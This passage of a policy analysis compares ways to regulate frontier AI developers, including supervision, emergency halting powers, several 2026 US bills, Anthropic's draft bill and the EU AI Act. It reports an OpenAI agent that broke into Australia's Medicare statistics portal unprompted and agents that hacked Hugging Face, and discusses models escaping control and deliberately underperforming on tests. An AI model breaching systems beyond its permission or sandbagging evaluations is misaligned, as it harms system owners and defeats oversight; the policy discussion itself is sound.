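They also argue that many risks do not come from a single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models that are fairly safe separately might be dangerous together. Even a simple duty to disclose tests of each "new model" is hard to apply, because developers constantly adjust and combine existing ones. A law that regulated companies could require regular reports on everything they train, store or offer to customers.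 A law that applied only to models with dangerous properties would create a worse problem, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

Another option is to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this burdens far more businesses and puts responsibility on the wrong people. If training has left a model inclined to deceive, an employer who uses it to sort job applications is unlikely to notice.

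A developer could try to avoid a company-based law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few developers the split would be obvious. A more serious problem would arise if dangerous capabilities became cheap enough for companies well below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, though they expect the most advanced developers to need separate oversight even then.

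Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules for companies should be, so their approach could support anything from disclosure alone to inspection as intensive as that of nuclear plants. But it suits supervision well, because a supervisor studies how a whole company manages risk. Wills could replace the computing-power threshold with their spending threshold and keep the rest of the scheme unchanged.

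### Can officials learn what developers know?

Even supervisors with full access could not read everything, so they would depend on companies to select and organise information. Company staff could also avoid putting sensitive matters in writing. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that evasion is a bigger problem for every other form of regulation, and that a company caught hiding something would face a more expensive investigation. This is a good reason to expect supervisors to learn more than other regulators, but they might still not learn enough.

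Access also creates a security risk, because spies could target the supervisors to steal the companies' secrets. Supervisors could reduce this risk by examining the most sensitive material at the companies' offices instead of taking copies.

A legislature could also try to close the information gap while giving the government much less discretion. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers report on their models, the risks they find and their precautions. Some of this information would go only to the government, and some would also go to other developers and independent experts. An incident in Australia is a test of whether reporting would be enough.

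### The Medicare portal breach

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, hacked into the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent broke into the portal after failing to get unpublished data from a health-statistics institute.

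The direct harm was small. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). But it took three months for the news to reach the prime minister's office, and the delay had several causes:

| Period | Length | What happened | What could have shortened it |
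|---|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | Closer monitoring of agents in training and testing |
| August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days | OpenAI had recorded the breach but had not told Australia | A duty to report by a deadline |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 days | OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the news then moved slowly through the government | A named contact and staff trained for such incidents |

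A duty to report would have affected mainly the second period, because reporting deadlines normally start when a company learns of an incident. They do little about a breach the company has not noticed, and OpenAI found this one only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs. A supervisor might have asked in advance how the company monitored agents with internet access and required better monitoring, but it could easily have missed the breach too.

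By September, a power to stop the model would have added little, because OpenAI had found no sign that the agent still had access to the portal. The power could have been more useful earlier, if officials had known enough to bar agents without safeguards from the open internet until OpenAI could monitor them properly. Requiring a licence for public release would not have helped, because the agent was being used internally. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the unauthorised access took place during training and evaluation.

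Australia would also have had trouble enforcing such an order against an American company's internal tests. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's review of the incident, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, recommends encouraging AI companies to do research in Australia, partly to give the government more leverage over them. The review found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in timing and method, and recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. In November the government went further and announced compulsory reporting and a new regulator (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026).

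The breach is therefore strong evidence for compulsory reporting, some evidence for continuous oversight of what companies do internally, and weak evidence for a power to stop a model.

### Do officials need experience before a crisis?

The Australian review supports the claim that unprepared officials respond badly. The government had well-tested procedures for malicious hacking, but they were not designed to recognise and handle an AI agent that broke into a system without being told to. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. The Commerce Department's June order may be another example, since it covered all foreign use of two models when narrower controls were available. It is impossible to know whether experienced supervisors would have chosen narrower controls.

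But governments can gain experience without the power to block models. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute already test models by agreement with developers. Supporters of supervision reply that under these agreements, testers see only what companies choose to show them, which may leave out models used internally. That justifies a legal right to information, but not necessarily a power to block. Wills also thinks that the authority to make real decisions would help governments recruit people they cannot pay as much as AI companies do. This is plausible, though the recruits might later want jobs at the companies they supervise.

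### Does a legal power make requests credible?

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that the threat of punishment gives supervisors leverage in negotiations. If so, a regulator that could block models would rarely need to. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 fits this argument at least as well as the case for voluntary cooperation. No law required the delay, but OpenAI agreed to it soon after Commerce acted against Anthropic.

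Officials could use the same leverage to make improper requests. An official who can delay a product could hint that a company should drop a lawsuit or stop criticising the government, and if the company gave in, there would be no order for a court to review. Wills acknowledges that supervisors may act arbitrarily, and relies on designing the regulator and choosing its staff carefully to prevent this. These safeguards are less reassuring if the politicians who choose the staff want to misuse the power.

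### Is published law fairer than improvised orders?

According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". "Regularly" may be too strong, since the best-documented cases are the June order and the delay of GPT-5.6. But neither came with a published standard. A statute could specify who decides, what evidence they need and how a company can appeal. Companies would then know the procedure beforehand, and smaller developers would depend less on having contacts in the White House.

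Supervision would remove only part of the uncertainty, because it leaves much to officials' judgement. Wills concedes that companies may not always know how to comply. But supervision would still improve on the June letter, because a court could check whether officials had followed the procedure and acted for a purpose that the law allows.

This is a good argument for legislation, but not for choosing standing powers over emergency powers. A law limited to emergencies could also include published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Neither kind of law would end improvisation unless Congress also restricted the older powers, because an administration that disliked the new regulator's decision could still send a developer another export-control letter.

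## What the American bills and the EU AI Act would let a regulator do

Three proposals in Congress would give the government statutory power to stop a dangerous model, in place of improvised orders like the Commerce Department's June letter. None was law in early December 2026. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act on December 2, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Legislators circulate such drafts for comment before formally introducing a bill. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act appeared about the same time. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July.

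Every unfinished bill lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress. Democrats will control it, but President Trump could still veto what it passes.

### How the three bills took shape

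The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published in June. That draft would have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The two sponsors separated out the part on frontier developers, revised it over seven weeks and narrowed the limits on state law. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

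None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. It may also be a drawback, because a single national rulebook was the main thing the earlier drafts offered developers in return for federal oversight. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

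All three American bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for testing advanced models. The table compares their main terms. Any terms taken from the July version of the FRONTIER Act may differ in the revised bill.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary on blocking, CAISI on limits to development | The new Commerce regulator | The Commerce Secretary (July version) |
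| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Must officials approve a release? | No separate licence, but models must meet federal safety standards | Yes | No |
| Grounds for blocking | An unacceptable danger, or for emergency orders a "serious and immediate danger" | The developer has not obtained approval | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk (July version) |
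| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Approval acts as the control | No |
| Limits on the pace of development | Yes | No | No |

The MONITOR Act is a full licensing law, so a shortage of staff at the regulator would slow every release, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would let every release go ahead. Under the SAFE AI Act, which falls between the two, a developer would not have to wait for a licence but would have to meet standards written by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could still intervene.

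Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The result would be the same, since OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but a licensing law would change the procedure considerably. It would apply to every covered developer, including those on good terms with the White House, and a refusal to grant a licence would be a formal decision that a company could try to contest.

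### What the July FRONTIER Act contained

The July bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That figure included the original training run and any later substantial modification. California's failed SB 1047 used the same threshold, which had the same weakness.

Duties under the bill would increase with the size of the developer. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to outside audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, gives the deadline for incident reports as 72 hours. The government would license the auditors but not the models.

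The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that these orders could also reach models that a developer was using only internally, which a power over releases would not cover. But "imminent" sets a high bar. A model that would make an attack much easier may pose a grave danger long before anyone is preparing one.

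That commentary also criticises the bill for doing little to establish the office that would carry it out. This matters for an emergency power because somebody has to notice the danger, understand it and draft the finding. An office with few technical staff would probably have to take much of its evidence from the developer.

The AI Kill Switch Act would instead give the emergency decision to the Homeland Security Department, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Anthropic also circulated a draft emergency proposal, which Hashim (2026) considers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

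### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the company deploys them to customers or to its own staff. Developers would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This is close to the supervision Wills proposes, but with more emphasis on testing and less on how a company manages its risks.

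Testing before internal use is the most important part of this arrangement, since a test before public release would have come too late to prevent the Medicare breach. But a developer runs many versions of a model during training, and the standards would have to specify when an experiment becomes an internal deployment. Setting that point late would leave much of the risky activity untested, but setting it early would keep engineers waiting for an evaluator every day.

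The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent verification organisations instead. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of comments on the July bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI but a competitive market of verifiers can. Fathom promotes this approach. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation also expects verifiers to adapt faster than static rules. Both have a point about speed, since private firms can pay specialists more than a government department can.

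If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one. A government licence helps only if officials check the verifiers' work and withdraw licences from those that do it badly. To judge that work well, officials need some of the expertise that the private market was supposed to save them from recruiting.

Government evaluators do not depend on the company for pay, but working inside it would expose them to both cultural and material capture. The two designs therefore put different pressures on the tester, and both still need someone outside the company to review the results.

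ARI proposes a way to combine government and private checking. It would have the government do the checking at first, because an independent private market for this work does not yet exist and will take time to develop. The government could later hand the task gradually to private firms it has approved, while keeping its own authority to act. This order seems sensible, because officials who had tested models themselves would be better judges of the firms that replaced them. The risk is that the government hands over the work to save money before the firms are ready.

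### Bounds on the growth of capabilities

The most unusual provision of the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make a company set limits, and keep to them, on how fast its models become more capable or on the inputs it uses to develop them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development.

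The provision targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could test them. A power to block individual models does little to prevent this, because each model might pass its test and the next might arrive before officials have understood it. By then the company might also be relying on models it had never offered to the public.

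The draft allows three kinds of limit, and each would work differently:

- A bound on capabilities would restrict how much better a company's models could become in a given period. This addresses the danger most directly. But a developer cannot know exactly how capable a model will be until it has trained it, so it might break the limit without meaning to. Officials would also need a measure of capability that developers could not manipulate by doing deliberately badly on the tests.
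- A bound on inputs could restrict, for example, how much computing power a company used in training over six months. A developer can plan for this, and officials can check it against purchases and electricity use. Its effect would weaken as developers found ways to get more from the same computing power, so officials would have to tighten it repeatedly.
- A requirement for human oversight could say that a person must approve each new training run or each major change to the training method. This would slow a fully automated process to a speed at which people could follow it. It would achieve little if the person approved hundreds of changes a day that an AI system had already written and explained.

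These limits would turn CAISI, which now tests models by agreement, into a regulator with influence over a company's research plans, and they would not require an emergency. The power to set them is the clearest standing power in the three bills. It is also the one a mistaken or hostile official could do the most damage with, because a strict limit on one company would help all its rivals. Publishing the same limit for every developer would reduce that risk, but there would still be pressure from developers abroad, to whom an American limit would not necessarily apply.

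California legislators also introduced bills on self-improving AI and on independent oversight of frontier developers on the first day of their new session in December, according to Newsweek, but those bills are not law either.

### Halting orders now, most other measures after 18 months

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

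Some delay is reasonable, because the regulator would have to recruit staff, write safety standards, consult on them and arrange secure access to the companies. Rushed standards might be useless or fail in court.

But the order in which the powers take effect would create a period that neither side in the debate wants. For a year and a half, the secretary could stop a model without most of the system meant to show when doing so is justified. The evidence would have to come from CAISI's voluntary tests, the developers or a rival with a complaint, much as it did in June, so officials would initially know little more than their predecessors did. The statutory condition would still improve on the June letter. The secretary would need what Jacobs calls a "serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara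 Jacobs, 2026), and would no longer have to use an order about trade with foreigners to address safety.

Congress could shorten the dangerous part of this period without rushing the safety standards by first requiring developers to report incidents and let officials see test results. These duties need much less preparation than a full set of standards, and large developers already have to publish safety information under state law. The reports and test results would give the secretary better evidence for any halting order.

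The sponsors also promise civil penalties and due process, but the phrase "due process" leaves open whether a judge could quickly suspend a mistaken order. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A break-in like the one at the Medicare portal would be an example. This liability would give a developer a financial reason to delay a release when its tests went badly, though it would not stop the release.

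### A blueprint that expires

In August 2026 ARI published a blueprint for a federal law that would combine ordinary standards and checks with a residual emergency authority, in effect a reserve power. Officials could use the standards and checks for ordinary problems, so they would have less need to stretch the emergency authority to cover them.

The blueprint also has a nine-year sunset, meaning the law would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This would force legislators to reconsider the whole arrangement, which is useful because the technology may be unrecognisable by then. It would also give anyone who wants a weaker law a fixed date to prepare for, and they would only have to prevent a vote on renewal. The sunset puts no time limit on individual orders, so it would not help a company whose model officials had blocked in the second year.

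### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act already covers many of the same matters. It gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers over companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. Developers of such models must test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

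The Commission acts mainly through its AI Office, and its powers increase in strength:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient, or in order to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
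3. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can make binding any commitments that the developer offers.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that deliberately or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access or ignores a measure under Article 93. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

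A developer that refuses a request under Article 93 can be fined. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model has to meet only the general requirement that the measure be necessary and appropriate. The Act therefore words the condition more loosely for these stronger measures. However, EU law generally requires the Commission to act in proportion to the problem, and a developer could challenge such a request on that ground.

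Developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, sought mainly to postpone rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, and did not propose delaying the Commission's enforcement powers. By early December 2026, the Commission had held those powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how readily it would order a recall.

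The EU AI Act is weakest before a model is released. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A developer could therefore argue that a model still in its laboratory is outside the Commission's powers, whereas the SAFE AI Act would expressly cover internal deployment. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, partly fills the gap. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to assess systemic risks before release and to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable.

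### What three American states require

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the laws of California, New York and Illinois deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, but gives officials no power to block a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and lets officials fine developers but not block a model. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), but it too appears to let the developer decide whether to release a model.

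### One failed test under each law

Suppose a developer's staff find, a week before a model's planned release, that it can break into a simulated hospital network without help. The company's own safety framework treats this ability as dangerous. Managers believe new filters will stop customers from using this ability, and they want to keep the release date. Engineers at the company have been using the model for a month.

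Under current federal law, the managers may report the result to CAISI or keep it to themselves. If the Commerce Department learns of it, officials can ask for a delay or send an export-control letter, and the company will not know in advance what would satisfy the officials.

With the SAFE AI Act fully in force, government evaluators should have tested the model before the engineers began using it, so the result would probably have emerged a month earlier. The argument would then be over whether the federal standard applied to the model without its safeguards, in which case it would fail, or to the product that customers receive. To test the product, evaluators would have to try to defeat its filters, and a week might not be enough. Anthropic and the government had a similar dispute over Fable in June. The draft would provide staff to investigate the question and an official to decide it,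 but the answer would still depend on how CAISI or the new regulator wrote the standard.

During the Act's first 18 months, the same company would probably have no government evaluator on site. The Commerce Secretary could halt the release, but only after learning of the test and concluding that the danger was serious and immediate.

Under the MONITOR Act, the model could not go on sale on Monday unless the regulator had approved it. The company would have to persuade officials that the filters worked, and an independent verification organisation would check the evidence. Officials would not have to prove anything by the weekend. However, they could also delay a safe model, and requiring approval before release would not by itself stop the engineers from using the model in the meantime.

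The FRONTIER Act would leave officials much less time to act. Under the July version, the developer would have to file a transparency report before release, so Commerce might learn of the failed test within days. No binding federal standard would forbid the release. To stop it, the secretary would have to make a written finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would reply that a simulated attack does not make a real one imminent and that its filters reduce the danger. If the secretary accepted this and the filters failed a week later, the finding would be easier to write, but some users might already have misused the model. An order could at least cover the engineers' internal use.

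Under ARI's blueprint, a government tester, or an approved private one once the ordinary system had developed further, would check the model against the published standards. If those standards did not cover this ability, officials could use the residual emergency authority.

The European Commission would be unlikely to finish an evaluation within the week. A developer that had signed the safety chapter of the code of practice would have promised not to release the model until the risk was acceptable, but the developer would be the first to judge whether it was. The Commission could ask questions at once and seek a restriction or recall when the model reached the European market. The company could also release the model in the United States on Monday and delay it in Europe. That would only partly protect Europeans, since an attacker elsewhere could still use the model against a European hospital.

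In California, the failed test would probably not count as a critical safety incident, because the law defines those by events such as actual harm or a dangerous loss of control. The company would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it released the model. If its framework said that it would not release a model with this ability, and it released the model anyway, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue might lose less money by paying the penalty than by delaying the release for a week.

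## The case for powers limited to emergencies

An official who can order changes to a model at any time can always use that power to reward friendly companies or threaten unfriendly ones. Supporters of emergency powers would remove most of this leverage by letting officials stop a model only if they could show that it was causing, or was about to cause, harm on a scale that almost nobody would tolerate. Each order would expire soon after it was issued, and outside emergencies developers would answer to ordinary law.

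### Fewer decisions to influence

The more decisions a regulator makes about a company, the more reason the company has to court it. A supervisor constantly makes small decisions, such as whether a test was good enough or whether to drop a concern. The holder of an emergency power might go years without making one, so companies would gain little by befriending the officials. They could still gain a great deal by lobbying for legal conditions so narrow that officials could never use the power. But critics can read and attack the text of a bill, while a supervisor's decision to drop a concern may never become public.

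Limiting powers to emergencies also makes them harder to misuse for political ends. An official can pressure a company by hinting at a product delay only if the official could plausibly impose one. If the law required proof of impending mass casualties, a minister who disliked a company's politics could not make a believable threat. This protection fails if the same minister decides whether an emergency exists, so it depends on someone else, usually a judge, checking the claim quickly.

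A narrow power also confines coercion to harms that people widely agree on. People who disagree about AI's effects on jobs or political debate can mostly agree that a government should stop a model that is helping someone release a pathogen. Congress would not have to settle those other disputes first, and officials would gain no say over a model's political opinions. For much the same reason, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes limiting any blocking power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

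Amodei's essay, published in June 2026, also explains why Anthropic had long supported little more than transparency laws. Regulators often lack the information to make good rules, and a technology's effects can be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic had seen this in its own safety policy, where minor requirements could take up most of the effort while some of the biggest risks were not listed. Legislators could write an emergency law without such a list, though officials who cannot foresee the right rules may also fail to foresee an emergency. By June, however, Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough for binding rules, which weakens this argument for restraint.

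Finally, under emergency-only powers, a developer could release a model without asking permission and would know the few circumstances in which it might lose that model. Rasser stresses the harm done by unpredictability. The June order cut off Anthropic's customers for 18 days, and one of them, Legion LegalTech, told a court that the loss of access was threatening its survival. Businesses and foreign governments that fear another interruption may turn to Chinese models, which are cheaper and not far behind. But Rasser also uses this point to defend routine reviews, because a company can plan and budget for a scheduled review.

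### An emergency power with a permanent evaluator

Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, offers the most careful version of an emergency power. Congress would require a written justification for every order, strict time limits, a remedy in proportion to the danger, and review by the courts. The government would carry the burden of proof throughout. In an acute case, the process would run as follows:

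1. The agency receives a credible claim of a serious threat, such as a way around a model's safeguards.
2. It spends up to 72 hours checking that claim.
3. If the claim holds up, the agency issues a temporary order to reduce the danger.
4. Independent experts check the finding, and the agency completes a full written determination within 30 days. If it misses the deadline, the order lapses.

The remedy would depend on the problem. If people found a narrow way around a model's safeguards, the developer might only have to fix the weakness and monitor use. A model that gave moderate help to criminals could stay available to fewer users, with closer logging. Officials would temporarily restrict a model if it had a highly dangerous ability and its safeguards could be bypassed. They would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security.

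In June, this process would have required officials to decide which of these descriptions fitted Fable. It might not have restored access sooner, since the 30 days allowed for a written determination are longer than the standoff lasted. But the restriction might have been much narrower, and other developers could have learned from the determination.

A purpose-built law would also be easier to defend in court than the June letter. Legion's lawsuit relies on the major questions doctrine, under which American courts expect Congress to have clearly authorised any executive decision of great economic or political importance. The doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's ruling in February against tariffs the administration had imposed under emergency powers.

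Seventy-two hours is very little time to test a frontier model, since developers spend months testing their own. Rasser replies that the agency would be checking one claim against test results it already had. It would have these because every frontier model would go through a 30-day review before release. The emergency power therefore depends on a permanent agency with routine access to unreleased models.

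Rasser's proposal is therefore largely a standing regime. The review would be mandatory, and the milder remedies would cover problems that are not emergencies. Only the fast orders, issued before outside experts have checked the evidence, would be reserved for acute threats.

A legislature could stay closer to emergency-only powers by limiting the evaluator to gathering information. Developers would have to show it their models, but it could not delay a release. The evaluator would still have its earlier results to work from in a crisis, and officials would have less leverage over developers. However, it would need more resources than CAISI has. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, and cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year.

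### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would place a judge between the government and the developer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) describe most of the procedure:

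1. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department tests a developer's models. The developer may pay the evaluator, provided that the payment does not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk must tell Commerce within 72 hours.
3. If Commerce wants to stop the model, it must petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's.
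4. Commerce must show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The cause must be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.
5. The judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and must consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.
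6. Only the court can order the suspension. The draft bars every other federal agency and official from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

American judges often give some weight to an agency's technical judgement. Under this draft, a judge would decide afresh whether the model was dangerous, after hearing from government experts and from a company that knew the model much better than those experts did.

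This would be strong protection against political misuse, because under the draft the government would have to win in court before it could act. In 2026 the government penalised Anthropic first and defended itself in court afterwards.

### Critics of the draft, and Anthropic's reply

Hashim argues that the bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, notes that the bill requires the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which Calvin thinks would probably leave courts with less power than they have now.

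Hashim's other main complaint is that the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Commerce could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model, even though the bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim does think the draft handles companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does.

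Congress could correct the one-sided instruction to the judge with a single clause, but weak evaluators are a deeper problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If lenient evaluators won most of the business, Commerce might never receive the warning meant to start the process.

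Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a basis for discussion and did not contain everything the company wanted. He said a power to halt models needs safeguards against abuse, but the standard should not be so high that officials could never use it when they needed to. The casualty and damage thresholds came from California law, and Cimino agreed it was probably time to reconsider them. Anthropic would also rewrite the section on state law so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its own models.

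Cimino added that the bill would not replace export controls or the government's other national-security powers. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on suspensions by any other agency. If Commerce could still send export-control letters, Anthropic could receive another order like June's. Otherwise, the federal government could obtain a suspension only through the court, and the weaknesses in the procedure would matter more.

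Cimino compared the procedure to the one American workplace-safety law uses for imminent dangers. Mowshowitz thinks the comparison counts against the draft. Under that law, the government can ask a district court for a temporary order to stop the danger without first notifying the employer, so the danger is stopped before the case is argued in full. Mowshowitz takes the risk of political abuse seriously but wants the same sequence for AI, in which the model is taken down first and the company can quickly challenge the order.

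### From "unacceptable" to "imminent"

The October draft was also much narrower than Anthropic's June proposal. In June, Amodei had compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. Under that proposal, a release could be blocked if it posed "unacceptable risks", which is a judgement about whether a model is safe enough. The October draft instead required a forecast of when harm would occur, and it did not include automated AI research among its three grounds for blocking a model.

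Anthropic had shown its reservations by July. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had nearly agreed on a bill about the risks of advanced AI. Anthropic objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power, and its disagreements with the senators put the bill on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by the news service Newsquawk.

Hashim thinks business interests won out over safety at Anthropic, but also that the company was protecting itself after the government had targeted it. The Commerce Department's letter came days after Amodei's essay, so by July Anthropic had direct experience of a blocking power without clear standards. Both explanations could be true, but neither settles whether the trigger is a good one, because a company with a legitimate fear of the government might still ask for more protection than the public should give it.

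Anthropic has since asked for more than an emergency power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, evaluators based inside companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. A week earlier, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had hacked it. The attack came from OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could carry out complex cyberattacks. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 700 agents were involved.

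According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, or pay up to $2 million a day. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model. A company that defied the order would have to pay up to $20 million a day, or up to $360 million over a period as long as the June standoff.

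The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered, and could update these rules as the technology changed. But developers could not tell from the statute when they might face an order, and the department that issues the orders would also decide much of what counts as an emergency. Anthropic's draft instead fixes the numbers in law and requires a judge to approve each order.

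The duty to build a working switch would be useful under any of these schemes, because a shutdown order achieves little if a company cannot find and stop every running copy of a model. Developers would have to maintain and test the switch all the time, so even this emergency law includes a standing duty.

### Britain's proposed power over data centres

Two British politicians have tried to add a similar power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the first amendment in the House of Commons, with support from 11 MPs and the campaign group Control AI. It would let a minister turn off a data centre or an AI system that posed a catastrophic risk to life, essential services or national security.

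Under the amendment described in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the minister would have to give the operator as much notice as possible, and the operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. After a shutdown, the operator would have to reduce the risk and introduce monitoring before restarting. Data centres would also have to install the necessary equipment in advance and hold regular emergency exercises. The government did not endorse the amendment.

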